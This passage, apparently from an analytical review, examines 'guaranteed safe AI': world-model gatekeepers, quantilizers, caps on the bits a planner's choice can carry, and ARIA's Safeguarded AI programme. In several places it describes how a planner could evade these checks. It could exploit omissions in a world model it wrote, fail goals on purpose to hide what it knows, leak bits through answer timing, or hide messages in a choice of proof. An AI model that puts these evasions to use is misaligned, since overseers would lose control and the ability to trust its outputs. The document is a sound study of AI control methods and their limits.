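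The method works because energy is conserved. It works less well for information, because even a weak signal can matter. Bird and Layzell's circuits responded to faint radio signals from outside the experiment, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive mains filtering. Bounding the energy that crosses a computer's boundary does little to bound the messages that cross it. Isolation can also fail in practice. OpenAI later reported that its agents had reached outside systems while under evaluation in July 2026.

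Closing off these channels also has drawbacks, and engineers can shut out less of the world when an AI has to act on more of it. Two neighbouring vessels may share a pipe because a second one is expensive, and a planner that balances a power grid is useful only because the grid connects to so much else.

### Specifications that hold in every world

The highest level in the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues uses no world model, so an omitted causal channel cannot make a guarantee at that level false. For example, a program can check that a schedule never opens the steam valve for more than three minutes in any hour, and this holds whether or not the plant has a shared pipe.

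But the owners care about the tank's temperature, and a rule about the schedule's contents is only a proxy for it. Linking the two again requires a claim about the world. Because of the shared pipe, a schedule that never opens the steam valve could still overheat the tank if it left the drain open.

Some outputs are valuable without such a link. If an AI writes a mathematical proof, anyone can check it, and the theorem holds in every world. The result may be useful to science and the economy, and only the checker has to work correctly. The guarantee still assumes that the checker's computer behaves as its designers intended, an assumption that RowHammer calls into question. The guarantee also covers only the theorem. If the AI can choose among many valid proofs, it could use its choice to pass a message to whoever reads the proof, even if the mathematics is correct.

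### Whether reality is partly unknown

Hatfield-Dodds objects to world models because reality is "not just complicated; it's also partially unknown". He sees a substantial difficulty in every gap between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. His main example is the screening of DNA orders. He says about 40 per cent of the RNA in the human body is unknown, and that scientists recently discovered that some of it assembles itself into rectangles in the gut, for reasons nobody really understands.

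*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that proofs about real machines rest on the current laws of physics, and that people's understanding of these laws sometimes changes radically. The next revision could make a proof of safety irrelevant.

Goertzel's worry is the weaker of the two for the systems proponents have in mind. New physical theories have mostly changed predictions for conditions nobody had measured, such as very high speeds or very small distances. They have barely changed predictions of how fast steam heats water. The worry would be serious for an AI that could discover new physics and act on it, but Ammann's reply to critics excludes such systems.

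Existing science could explain all the failures described above. Some specialist could have explained beforehand how Thompson's circuit, the evolved radio, the duplicated packets and the reinstalled key worked. RowHammer comes closest to an exception, but it also results from ordinary electrical interference between neighbouring parts. Modellers left these effects out to keep the work manageable, or because they did not think of them. This is partly good news for proponents, since the missing knowledge existed and a wider group of reviewers might have supplied it. But it also means that Hatfield-Dodds's objection understates the problem in well-understood domains, where a model can omit a dangerous route even when every relevant fact is in the textbooks.

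His objection is strongest in biology. The tank's engineers can bound unknown sources of heat because a source's effect is limited by its size. But a few virus particles can multiply into billions inside a body, and the harm they do depends on details of human cells that nobody has fully described. An allowance for unexplained causes large enough to cover that would forbid almost everything. Ammann tries to find a narrow boundary here by proposing to check only whether a virus can enter human cells, but this would require a complete list of the ways a virus can enter.

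An omission in the tank's model is also easier to discover than one in a biological model. If the liquid warms while the steam is off, a thermometer shows it within minutes, whereas a harmful sequence might give no sign until people fall ill. A tank monitor that watches only modelled variables would still miss an effect that first appears in other variables. The engineers could also remove a known pipe from a model and see how often a planner chooses plans that the omission affects.

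## Whether the checker's model can keep up with the planner

A very capable planner may know of effects that the engineers left out of their world model, and critics fear that the model used to check the planner won't keep up with what it knows. Dalrymple and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a planner's abilities.

One objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that the world may be too complex, for instance too chaotic, to model accurately enough even in principle. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI reply that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which requires it to predict what its actions will do. They conclude that if AI systems can become powerful enough to be a serious danger, accurate enough world models must be possible.

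This is a good answer to the objection from chaos, because chaos that kept the engineers from making predictions would also keep the planner from making them. But the engineers also need a model that covers the right plans and that they can inspect.

### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of the step from ability to knowledge. They consider an environment with finitely many states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. An agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* subgoals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Anyone who can question this agent can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

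√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent can try to meet a goal by committing to see a certain outcome either at most *k* times in a long series of attempts or more than *k* times. A competent agent commits to whichever is likelier, and its first action reveals the choice. Raising *k* until the agent switches shows roughly how often it expects the outcome. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

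The bound is weak for rare events. If δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, the error for an event with a probability of one in a thousand can be almost five times the probability itself. To guarantee an error of at most half the probability, the agent would need to handle goals with about 9,000 subgoals, or about nine million for a one-in-a-million event. The agent may know more than the theorem guarantees, but a safety guarantee is mostly about improbable transitions, which Richens and colleagues note the agent need not have learned at all.

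### One path and every path

A planner trying to overheat the heated tank needs to predict that four minutes of steam with the drain shut will take the liquid past 50 degrees. It can be badly wrong about foaming, the cold feed and the neighbouring vessel, because its plan involves none of them. The plan is still very dangerous if it works nine times out of ten, but a model that wrongly certifies one plan in ten is useless to a gatekeeper.

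If each of the three valves can only be open or shut, there are about 10⁴³³ possible schedules for an eight-hour shift. The planner has to be right about only one of them, while the verifier's model must not underestimate the danger of any schedule it certifies. The verifier doesn't have to check each schedule separately, because a single bound on the heating rate covers them all. It can also refuse any schedule outside the conditions that the engineers understand, though, like other conservative models, it may then reject some safe schedules. But the engineers must then know the limits of their understanding, which they can't learn from the planner's success on one schedule.

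A planner can also cause harm it cannot predict if it can try plans and keep those that work, as the search in Thompson's experiment did. Dalrymple and colleagues' argument is strongest for a catastrophe that an AI would have to cause on its first attempt, since trial and error could not help.

Even if the planner has an accurate model, the engineers may be unable to use it. The method of Richens and colleagues estimates a separate probability for each state, action and outcome, so a system described by six quantities, each divided into 100 bands, would require estimates for a trillion states. Their theorem also assumes that the agent tries to achieve the goals it receives. A planner could hide what it knows by failing some goals on purpose, which would make the extracted model wrong in places the planner chose.

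An accurate model can also be too complicated to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this for models of human behaviour, since a highly accurate one would itself amount to a general AI. They are more hopeful about other domains, and point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. A small, readable model can therefore be enough to check a very large planner. But chess is a favourable example, because its rules list everything that can affect a game, and nobody has such a list for the tank.

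The planner's model may also lack what the verifier needs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. A planner rewarded for throughput can do well with a model that contains little information about the hottest point in the tank.

### Whether every method is equally exposed

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method rests on beliefs that could be false. They add that if no one can make a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably no one can ensure it at all.

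That inference isn't justified. Using a list of already tested schedules requires only the assumption that the tank will behave as it did before, not a model of how it heats. If we call this assumption a very small world model, the claim is true, but it gives no reason to think that engineers can build the much larger model needed to certify new schedules.

The reply also leaves out selection, which can undermine an assumption only if it holds for some plans and fails for others. Tests on sample tasks and human review both rest on such assumptions. If a planner is rewarded for reviewers' approval, its search favours dangerous plans whose danger the reviewers miss. A gatekeeper has the same weakness if its world model is flawed, but not if the model is sound.

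Other methods leave the search less to exploit. The list of tested schedules limits the planner to a few options. If the developers relied on the AI caring about the tank's safety, their assumption about its values might be false, but the planner could not make it false by choosing a different schedule.

The comparison therefore favours guaranteed safe AI over testing and human approval, the methods Dalrymple and colleagues mainly criticize, but not over methods that restrict the planner's options. Ammann makes the argument more cautiously in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She says that, short of a solution to "ambitious alignment", meaning an AI with the right goals, it is not clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

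### The systems and domains that proponents claim

Ammann intends the approach for AI systems more capable than those that could greatly help rogue actors cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover new physics by computation alone. Such systems might manipulate people, copy themselves out of their developers' control, or do research and improve themselves. Ammann expects present safety methods to be inadequate for them, and proposes to contain them while still getting useful work out of them.

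The upper limit excludes planners that know physics nobody else knows, but it still allows planners that know of an ordinary effect missing from the engineers' model. AI may also stay within the band only briefly, because a system that can improve itself could exceed the upper limit.

Ammann excludes chaotic and poorly understood domains, as well as problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. By excluding chatbots, she concedes part of Dickson's second limitation. Dickson argues that the gravest AI threats are too complex to model, so nobody will obtain strong guarantees against them. To decide whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation, for example, a modeller would have to know who will read it and what they will do with it, because even a true statement can mislead people when someone takes it out of context.

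For the remaining threats, Ammann proposes containment. The engineers do not have to model everything a hostile AI might do if it can act only through outputs whose effects they can bound, such as a valve schedule. The effects of a research report that people read and act on are much harder to bound, so proponents also consider limiting how much information reaches people.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed domains when arguing that guaranteed-safe AI is feasible, but powerful AI when arguing that it is important. He adds that the two claims often come from different people. The examples in the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues allow a rough test of his complaint. The table compares those examples with Ammann's later criteria.

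| Proposed application | What the world model has to cover | Fit with Ammann's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | Allowed inputs and attackers' abilities | Good |
| Rewriting old software without bugs | What the old code was meant to do | Good |
| Running a shared computing centre | Tenants, resources and secured hardware | Good |
| Self-driving cars | The car, its surroundings and other road users | Partial, since individual drivers matter |
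| Household robots | Homes, tasks and the robot's limits | Partial, since individual residents matter |
| Screening DNA orders | How molecular structure relates to disease | Disputed |
| Medical diagnosis | The human body and outside causes of disease | Poor |
| Stabilizing the climate | The climate under different interventions | Doubtful, since weather is chaotic |

Only three of the eight fit comfortably, and all three concern computing, so the complaint is fair to the position paper. It is less fair to Ammann, who stresses protecting critical infrastructure. Verified infrastructure would be harder for a rogue AI to attack, whether or not that AI was behind a gatekeeper. But protecting infrastructure does not contain the powerful AI, and it leaves everything outside the protected systems as vulnerable as before. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked what fraction of economically valuable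 work the approach could cover. An estimate would make the complaint much easier to judge.

### World models written by AI

Dickson's fourth limitation concerns timing. He accepts that AI is likely to help with proofs, but he expects modelling and specification to be the hardest work, and he saw little sign of AI helping there. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying sciences, so adding many AI systems of roughly human ability would not obviously change the outcome. He therefore expects major help to arrive only with superintelligence, which would be too late.

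Ammann cites rapid progress in automated theorem proving, from 26 to 63 per cent on one benchmark within a year, but this supports a part of the argument that Dickson already accepts. Her more relevant proposal is an assistant for writing formal models, like those programmers use for code. It would suggest parts of a model, propose changes, and look for consequences that would surprise the engineers, revealing gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that language models could write probabilistic programs that describe the world. People can read such programs, unlike the weights of a neural network, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be a main difficulty.

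Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, tested how well language models write the rules of games as programs, which a conventional planner then used to choose its moves. All the experiments together cost about two dollars. In Connect Four, a planner with such a program beat the language model that wrote it by 29 games to 1. For small games with complete rules, a program that passed a test on randomly played games was also correct in the positions the planner visited.

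Aguilar Martín then added a rule to another game that decided only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of games between competent players. A program without this rule could get a perfect score on the random test. It was right about more than 98 per cent of the positions that the planner reached, but the planner using it won only 40 per cent of games against an opponent with the true rules. When both sides had equal knowledge, the planner won about 50 per cent.

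If a fraction *r* of random games involves a rule, the chance that *N* random games all miss it is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For this rule, 20 games would miss it 60 per cent of the time and 100 games 8 per cent. If a rule mattered in one random game out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 games would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, but a planner that seeks out the situations where the rule matters would still encounter it constantly.

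More data did not fix the program. The language models translated the rules in their instructions into code, but they did not infer the missing rule, even from examples chosen to show it. If this holds for physical systems, an engineer who forgets to mention the shared drainpipe cannot count on the AI to notice it in the records. The result comes from one author's experiments, which deliberately left out a rule. The omission led to lost games, and no safety proof depended on the program.

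Testing the kind of play that the planner produces can be far more effective than random testing. Aguilar Martín built another game so that random testing would miss a fault. Replacing one of 2,000 random games with one played by a trusted, competent player exposed it. For the tank, this would mean running the kind of schedule that a strong planner chooses, with the danger that involves.

Language models can also add things that don't belong in a world model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 game models that ran correctly, and only 28 matched the reference exactly. The usual fault was added structure. Whether an addition is harmless in a gatekeeper depends on what it does. An extra source of heat makes the tank's model more cautious, but an invented rule that the liquid always mixes evenly could hide a hot spot. *Foundation World Models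 for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a proposal for AI-written models that software can verify, acknowledges that generated programs may be inconsistent and that drift in a model or specification can amplify errors.

### Errors that the writer and the planner share

An AI-written world model is a weaker check if the planner has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote it. Suppose the planner fails to recognize 1 per cent of dangerous schedules and avoids the rest, and the world model also misses 1 per cent. One dangerous schedule in 10,000 gets past both if their errors are independent, but one in 100 does if their errors are the same, because the gatekeeper then blocks only schedules the planner would already have avoided.

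The planner and the checker's model are likely to share errors when they learned from much the same text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes agents that already use language models in both roles. One model proposes an action, another that developers have trained as a world model predicts the result, and the agent acts only if the prediction is favourable. The survey reports that this improves performance on web tasks and prevents catastrophic actions. That is evidence that the check catches ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show what happens when the planner searches hard for an action that the checker's model will accept.

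The danger is greater if a single AI writes the world model and later plans against it. Deliberately exploiting the model requires knowing what it leaves out, and the AI that wrote it would know. It could omit the drainpipe without writing anything false, so an auditor who read the model line by line would find every line correct. Ammann warns against fully automating world modelling because of both mistakes and scheming. She wants narrow AI systems to assist human experts, who would remain able to audit the whole model.

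Engineers could also ask AI systems from different developers to write models independently, and certify only plans that are safe in all of them. The models seem to vary enough for this to help. On one set of tasks in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, 10 of 11 models written by Claude included random events, compared with 1 of 11 written by GPT-5.6 Sol. But many differences would only reflect reasonable choices about how to describe a situation, and each one could lead the gatekeeper to refuse harmless plans. If the engineers' instructions omit the drainpipe, all the models may omit it too.

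### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple founded at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described here to build such a system. ARIA's programme page lists a budget of £59 million. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

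In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, the programme cancelled its selection of a dedicated team that it had planned to fund to develop AI systems that could use its modelling and proof tools. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive "by default", so a dedicated team would add much less. He said that his conviction in the programme's vision had not changed.

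Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, set out the new plan in the second version of the programme thesis in May 2026. The plan moves £18 million from training AI systems to an open-source toolkit for modelling and verification. It starts with cybersecurity because the need is urgent and AI could reduce the effort proofs require, which used to grow steeply with system size. According to the thesis, timely international consensus on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the plan concentrates instead on making society more resilient.

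The programme also dropped a planned call for projects in physical domains. Its original plan allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have shown how to offer such systems more safely than through a general chat service. According to the programme page, the pace of AI progress falsified that hypothesis. Existing projects in physical domains continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, and ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects.

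These reasons all concern the speed of AI progress, the best use of the money and the prospects for international agreement. None involves a planner defeating a world model or a world model withstanding one. They do bear on Dickson's point about timing, since help with formal methods arrived sooner than Dalrymple had expected, but so did the risky systems that gatekeepers were supposed to contain.

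The change affects which evidence will arrive first. Cybersecurity projects will test proofs about software and hardware that people designed, where Fisher and colleagues have already had some success. They will provide less evidence about systems like the tank. Ammann's thesis leaves those systems for later, and the programme ends in late 2027.

The thesis also leaves open how much AI can contribute to this work. Its approach assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up modelling and proof without anyone having to trust them blindly. Ammann accepts that the speedup still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are, and asks whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

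## Limiting how hard the planner searches

If engineers doubt that their world model errs only on the safe side, they can still limit how strongly the planner selects among certified plans. Proponents give this as their second reply to the argument from optimization pressure. They accept that the model wrongly certifies some plans, and try to make the planner unlikely to pick one. Engineers can give the planner a goal that it can fully meet, keep its choices close to a base distribution, or leave it very little choice.

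### Goals that the planner can fully meet

Dalrymple and colleagues require that an AI be able to fully satisfy its specification, which rules out scores that can grow forever. But limiting the score is not enough. The probability that the heated tank stays below 50 degrees can never exceed 1, yet a planner maximizing it could always do a little more, for instance by locking the operators out of the control room. This incentive ends only if the score has a threshold, such as a risk below one in a million, beyond which the planner gains nothing.

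Even with a safety threshold, maximising throughput still pushes schedules towards 50 degrees. Ammann suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that engineers write a separate performance specification and combine it with the safety specification as a reach-avoid problem, in which a plan must reach an acceptable result while avoiding unsafe states. For the tank, a schedule might have to deliver 9,000 litres by the end of the shift without ever reaching 50 degrees. A schedule that delivers 9,500 litres is then no better than one that delivers 9,000.

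How much this helps depends on the target. If half of the schedules that operators write deliver 9,000 litres, the planner can submit an ordinary one. If only one in a million does, the planner has to select about as hard as if it were picking the best of a million. Owners may also raise the target each time the planner meets it, and then they and the planner together maximize throughput in steps.

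A target also does not determine which of the successful schedules the planner submits. One old objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that such an agent might build a maximizer to reach its target, since maximizing is a very effective way to do so. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment non-profit, raises this objection and describes a rule that may avoid it.

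### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, proposed the rule. A quantilizer ranks the plans in a base distribution by their score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.01 and a base distribution of schedules that operators would write, it submits a random schedule from the most productive 1 per cent. Operators would hardly ever hand the job to a maximizer, so a quantilizer would rarely do it either.

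Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal version. Let D(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* under the base distribution. The quantilizer submits *a* with probability D(*a*)/*q* if the plan is above the cut-off and with probability 0 if it is below. A plan exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than D(*a*)/*q*. Adding up over any set *E* of plans gives

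Q(*E*) ≤ D(*E*)/*q*,

where Q(*E*) is the probability that the quantilizer submits a plan from *E*. Nothing becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

If wrongly certified schedules make up one in a million of the certified schedules that operators would write, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 submits one with a probability of at most one in 10,000. The engineers don't need to know which schedules these are or why the model misjudges them. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked any of the apples. If the heap holds 10,000 apples and the picker chooses at random among the 100 that look best, the chance of picking the rotten one is at most 1 per cent, even if rot makes apples look delicious.

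The table below shows the cap's effect in the earlier worked example, where one in a thousand certified plans was wrongly certified and scores followed normal distributions. In the third column, wrongly certified plans score one standard deviation higher on average than correctly certified ones. In the fourth, they have the same average score but twice the spread.

| Planner | Average score of safe plans it would pick | Risk, higher average | Risk, double spread | Highest risk under any scores |
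|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw from the base distribution | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Best of a million | 4.9 | 7.6% | 99.5% | 100% |

The last column matters most for a guarantee because engineers rarely know how the scores of wrongly certified plans are distributed. With *q* = 0.01, the risk is at most 10 per cent even if every wrongly certified plan outscores every safe one.

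Accuracy on typical plans therefore becomes useful again. Engineers can multiply the error rate from ordinary shifts by 1/*q* to get a limit on the error rate of a quantilized schedule, whereas the ordinary rate is little help in judging a schedule picked as the best of a million. To show by testing that the risk is below one in a thousand per shift, they would need about 300,000 ordinary shifts without a failure at *q* = 0.01, compared with about three billion for the best of a million schedules. Some 270 similar plants would run 300,000 shifts in a year, though they would have to be similar in the ways that matter, including their drainpipes.

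The cap also holds against a planner with harmful goals if a simple trusted program draws the schedules. The program can draw 100 schedules from the base distribution, pass them through the gatekeeper, and let the planner choose one that passes. However the planner chooses, no schedule becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The draw has to be random and outside the planner's control. If the planner writes the schedule itself, it can always submit one that operators would write once in a trillion shifts.

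### What the cap assumes

Carey examines a more general case, where a plan's true value is its score plus a hidden part that the score omits. Human demonstrations limit how bad the hidden part is on average. Suppose that hidden damage is equivalent to the tank's owners losing at most 10 litres per shift, averaged over the operators' schedules. If hidden effects can only do harm, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 loses at most 1,000 litres per shift to them. If hidden effects can also add up to 5 litres, the limit rises to 1,495, because small benefits on most shifts could have masked greater damage on a few. With no limit on hidden benefits, only direct imitation of the operators keeps a guarantee.

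The tank's safety requirement is the favourable kind, because a schedule either overheats the liquid or does not, and no number of safe shifts makes up for one in which it overheats.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from networks that imitate people, says that the guarantee fails if a plan's hidden cost has no upper limit. Carey's theorem requires only a limit on the average cost of ordinary plans. But the commenter's concern still matters in practice, because if one ordinary schedule in ten million would destroy the town, no realistic set of records would reveal it, and the engineers would underestimate the average.

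Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, though the designer wanted it to travel. Agents trained to maximize the score exploited the flaw on all three tasks, and quantilizers trained on human demonstrations outperformed them. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. A guarantee limits the loss but does not ensure a better average, and a network trained on a small selection of demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer. Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) had independently used the same idea for planning in a learned world model.

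### Repeated use

If the risk bound is one in 10,000 per shift, the bounds sum to 1 after 10,000 shifts and no longer rule anything out. At three shifts a day, that takes about nine years. If the owners will accept a total risk of 1 per cent, they can use the quantilizer for 100 shifts, or about a month. They could use it for longer by quantilizing once and running the same schedule every shift, but that schedule would ignore the day's conditions.

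Quantilizers limit harm less well when it builds up over several shifts. Suppose an unusual schedule leaves residue in the drain, and using it three shifts in a row blocks the drain. If operators write that schedule one time in a hundred, independently each time, their chance of blocking the drain over three shifts is one in a million. If the schedule belongs to the most productive 1 per cent, the quantilizer may submit it every time. The quantilizer can make an outcome at most 100 times as likely as operators would in one shift, but up to 100³, or a million, times as likely over three. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

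The remedy is to apply the cap to the whole sequence of decisions. The factor of 100 then covers the full year, so the planner can steer only a few shifts away from what operators would do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for Markov decision processes, in which each action moves a system randomly between a finite number of states. It shows that a computer can find the best such policy in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. Its account of repeated decisions assumes that costs are independent, an assumption that the residue in the drain might violate.

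### Limits on average divergence

Developers already restrain language models in a way that resembles a quantilizer. *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that training on human feedback usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original. But this divergence is an average, while a quantilizer caps the factor by which the probability of any single plan can increase.

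The difference is large for rare events. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. If wrongly certified plans make up one in a million of that distribution, the quantilizer submits them at most 0.01 per cent of the time. Another planner with the same divergence could submit them 38 per cent of the time, provided that it otherwise followed the base distribution.

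The looser rule improves performance only slightly. Under the formula that Aouad and colleagues proved in 2026 for normally distributed rewards, a divergence of 4.6 nats can raise the average reward by at most 3.0 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for the quantilizer if its score is accurate. *When to use quantilization* recounts Taylor's proof that no strategy under the same cap on the ratio can achieve a higher average score than a quantilizer, which gives the highest-scoring plans all the probability that the cap allows.

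*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models an optimizer that starts from an initial distribution over states and shifts probability towards those with a high proxy score, more strongly as its "optimizing power" rises. As this power grows without limit, all the probability ends up at the highest proxy score. The paper shows that even strong guarantees about how well the proxy matches human value across all states still allow proxies for which this outcome is catastrophic. Catastrophe also requires no hostile aim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), where an agent that optimizes a reward carrying no information about what people value very probably makes the world much worse than it is now.

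At finite power, the same kind of optimizer has a cap on how much it can raise a state's probability. In the standard form, known as a Boltzmann distribution, an optimizer with power β multiplies each state's probability by e^(β*g*), where *g* is the proxy score, and then rescales. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no state becomes more than e^β times as likely. That factor is 2.7 at a power of 1 and 22,000 at a power of 10, which would turn a base share of one in a million into a risk of up to 2.2 per cent. The simple model of training described earlier is an optimizer of this kind, and its power grows with every round because each round multiplies a schedule's probability by e^(ηr). With η = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, developers who stop after 46 rounds get about the same cap as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

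### Finding a safe base distribution

These calculations all start from a base distribution in which wrongly certified plans are rare. The tank's owners have such a distribution in their records, at least for how the plant has run so far. In most of the settings that worry AI safety researchers, nobody can write one down.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers the natural substitute, training a network on human behaviour and asking it what a good person would do. The network might imitate someone who only believes they are good. If the developers ask for an unusually capable person, they get better plans but also more of the dangers that capable people pose. Harder selection is also more likely to reach outputs that no human would have produced, such as those of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. One commenter regards this as the main problem and thinks an unsafe training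 distribution matters far more than the factor of 1/*q*.

Choosing plans at random gives no protection without a good base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers, among other decision rules, with a base distribution that treats all outcomes as equally likely. A random plan from the top 1 per cent of everything physically possible could be very strange. The tank's quantilizer is safe because its base distribution comes from operators, who rarely do anything disastrous.

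Another commenter suggests feeding the best outputs back into the network as new training data, so that its model of a fairly good biologist improves over time. This would erode the cap. After three rounds of learning to reproduce the top tenth of its own outputs, the network can be 1,000 times as likely to produce a given plan as it was at the start, although each round looks modest.

### Limiting what a choice can express

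Ammann proposes a different restriction, meant to stop an AI from hiding dangerous content in the details of a plan. The verifier would have to prove that the plan is correct and is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only submit that plan or decline, so its choice would carry at most one bit of information.

Requiring each task to have a single correct answer protects strongly against deliberate exploitation. A planner trying to overheat the tank cannot choose a schedule that does so. It can succeed only when a task's one correct answer is wrongly certified, and an honest planner would submit that answer too. But uniqueness does not remove selection, because the specification can itself pick out an extreme schedule. "The certified schedule that delivers the most litres" usually has one answer, and it is the one a maximizer would find, at the model's limit.

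If engineers use a target instead, it is hard to make the answer unique, because a great many schedules deliver 9,000 litres safely. The engineers could list all schedules in a fixed order and ask for the first that qualifies, but the verifier would then have to prove that every earlier schedule fails, out of as many as 10⁴³³. An earlier schedule may also be safe in reality and in the model but too hard to prove safe, and that alone would block the proof of uniqueness.

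As a fallback, Ammann would cap the entropy in the AI's choice of solution. Entropy here has to mean the number of options open to the planner, because a planner that submits the same dangerous schedule every day has zero entropy in the usual statistical sense. If trusted software draws 128 schedules from the base distribution and the planner picks one, the choice carries at most seven bits and no schedule becomes more than 128 times as likely. A cap on bits then works much like a quantilizer and needs a safe base distribution just as much.

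Bits also matter when people read the output. One commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and expected the approach not to handle AI systems that exploit it. Another commenter answered with a sketch. Assume that no message of fewer than N bits can manipulate a person, allow one bit per use, and allow at most N uses. The same commenter listed several problems with the idea:

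- An AI can leak further bits through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.
- People are also affected by drugs, disease and their surroundings, which need proofs of their own.
- A thousand hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand in a year, so N depends on the period.
- Nobody knows a safe value of N.

Such a budget is tight. An eight-hour schedule for three valves that can be open or shut contains 1,440 bits. If N were 1,000, an operator could not safely read even one freely chosen schedule, but could read a one-bit answer every shift for 11 months. Timing also leaks information, since an AI that can choose among 1,024 distinguishable delays before answering adds ten bits to each answer.

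The assumption about psychology has the form that a sound model needs, because it covers every message of a given length, whatever the message says. But there is no evidence for it. People often act on one-bit answers, and a false "yes" when someone asks whether a bridge is safe can do harm without any manipulation. The proof of correctness has to rule out such false answers.

### What weaker search costs

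*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing is probably uncompetitive. Selecting the best 1 per cent of outputs gains about 6.6 bits of optimization but takes 100 times the compute, and 20 bits would take a million times as much. A developer could use that compute for a larger network instead. A commenter replies that, if the safety problem were solved, one could train a second network on the selected outputs and so need the extra compute only once. Developers would need separate evidence that the second network stays within the cap.

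Dalrymple and colleagues worry about a "safety tax", since developers have an incentive to skip expensive precautions. They hope that guaranteed safe AI will spread its costs, because engineers can reuse specifications and verification methods for each new system. The loss from limiting search recurs, however, because a quantilized tank gives up some throughput on every shift. If one standard deviation in the worked example is 1 per cent of output, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 produces about 2 per cent less than a planner that compares a million schedules. Plant owners might accept that, particularly if a pump or a tank limits output anyway, but a company might not accept a limit on search if a rival's AI finds a far better drug or attack.

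Limiting the search gives less protection when good plans are rarer. Let *s* be the share of the base distribution that would accomplish the task, and *f* the share that is wrongly certified. To succeed reliably, the planner must select by a factor of about 1/*s*, which makes its risk of submitting a wrongly certified plan at most *f*/*s*. For the tank, with *s* at one in a hundred and *f* at one in a million, this risk is at most one in 10,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a harder case, where a network that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. If one human attempt in a trillion would succeed, the bound is useless unless wrongly certified plans are much rarer than that, and no test could show that they are.

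Taylor proposed "targeted impact" as a way around this trade-off. MIRI describes it as keeping the quantilizer's impact low in some restricted domain without requiring low impact overall. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says it is unclear how the resulting algorithm differs from an ordinary quantilizer and asks readers to explain the difference.

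## Monitoring the model during operation

Even a limited search can find a wrongly certified plan. The proponents' third safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the world model's predictions while a plan runs and triggers a fallback when they do not match.

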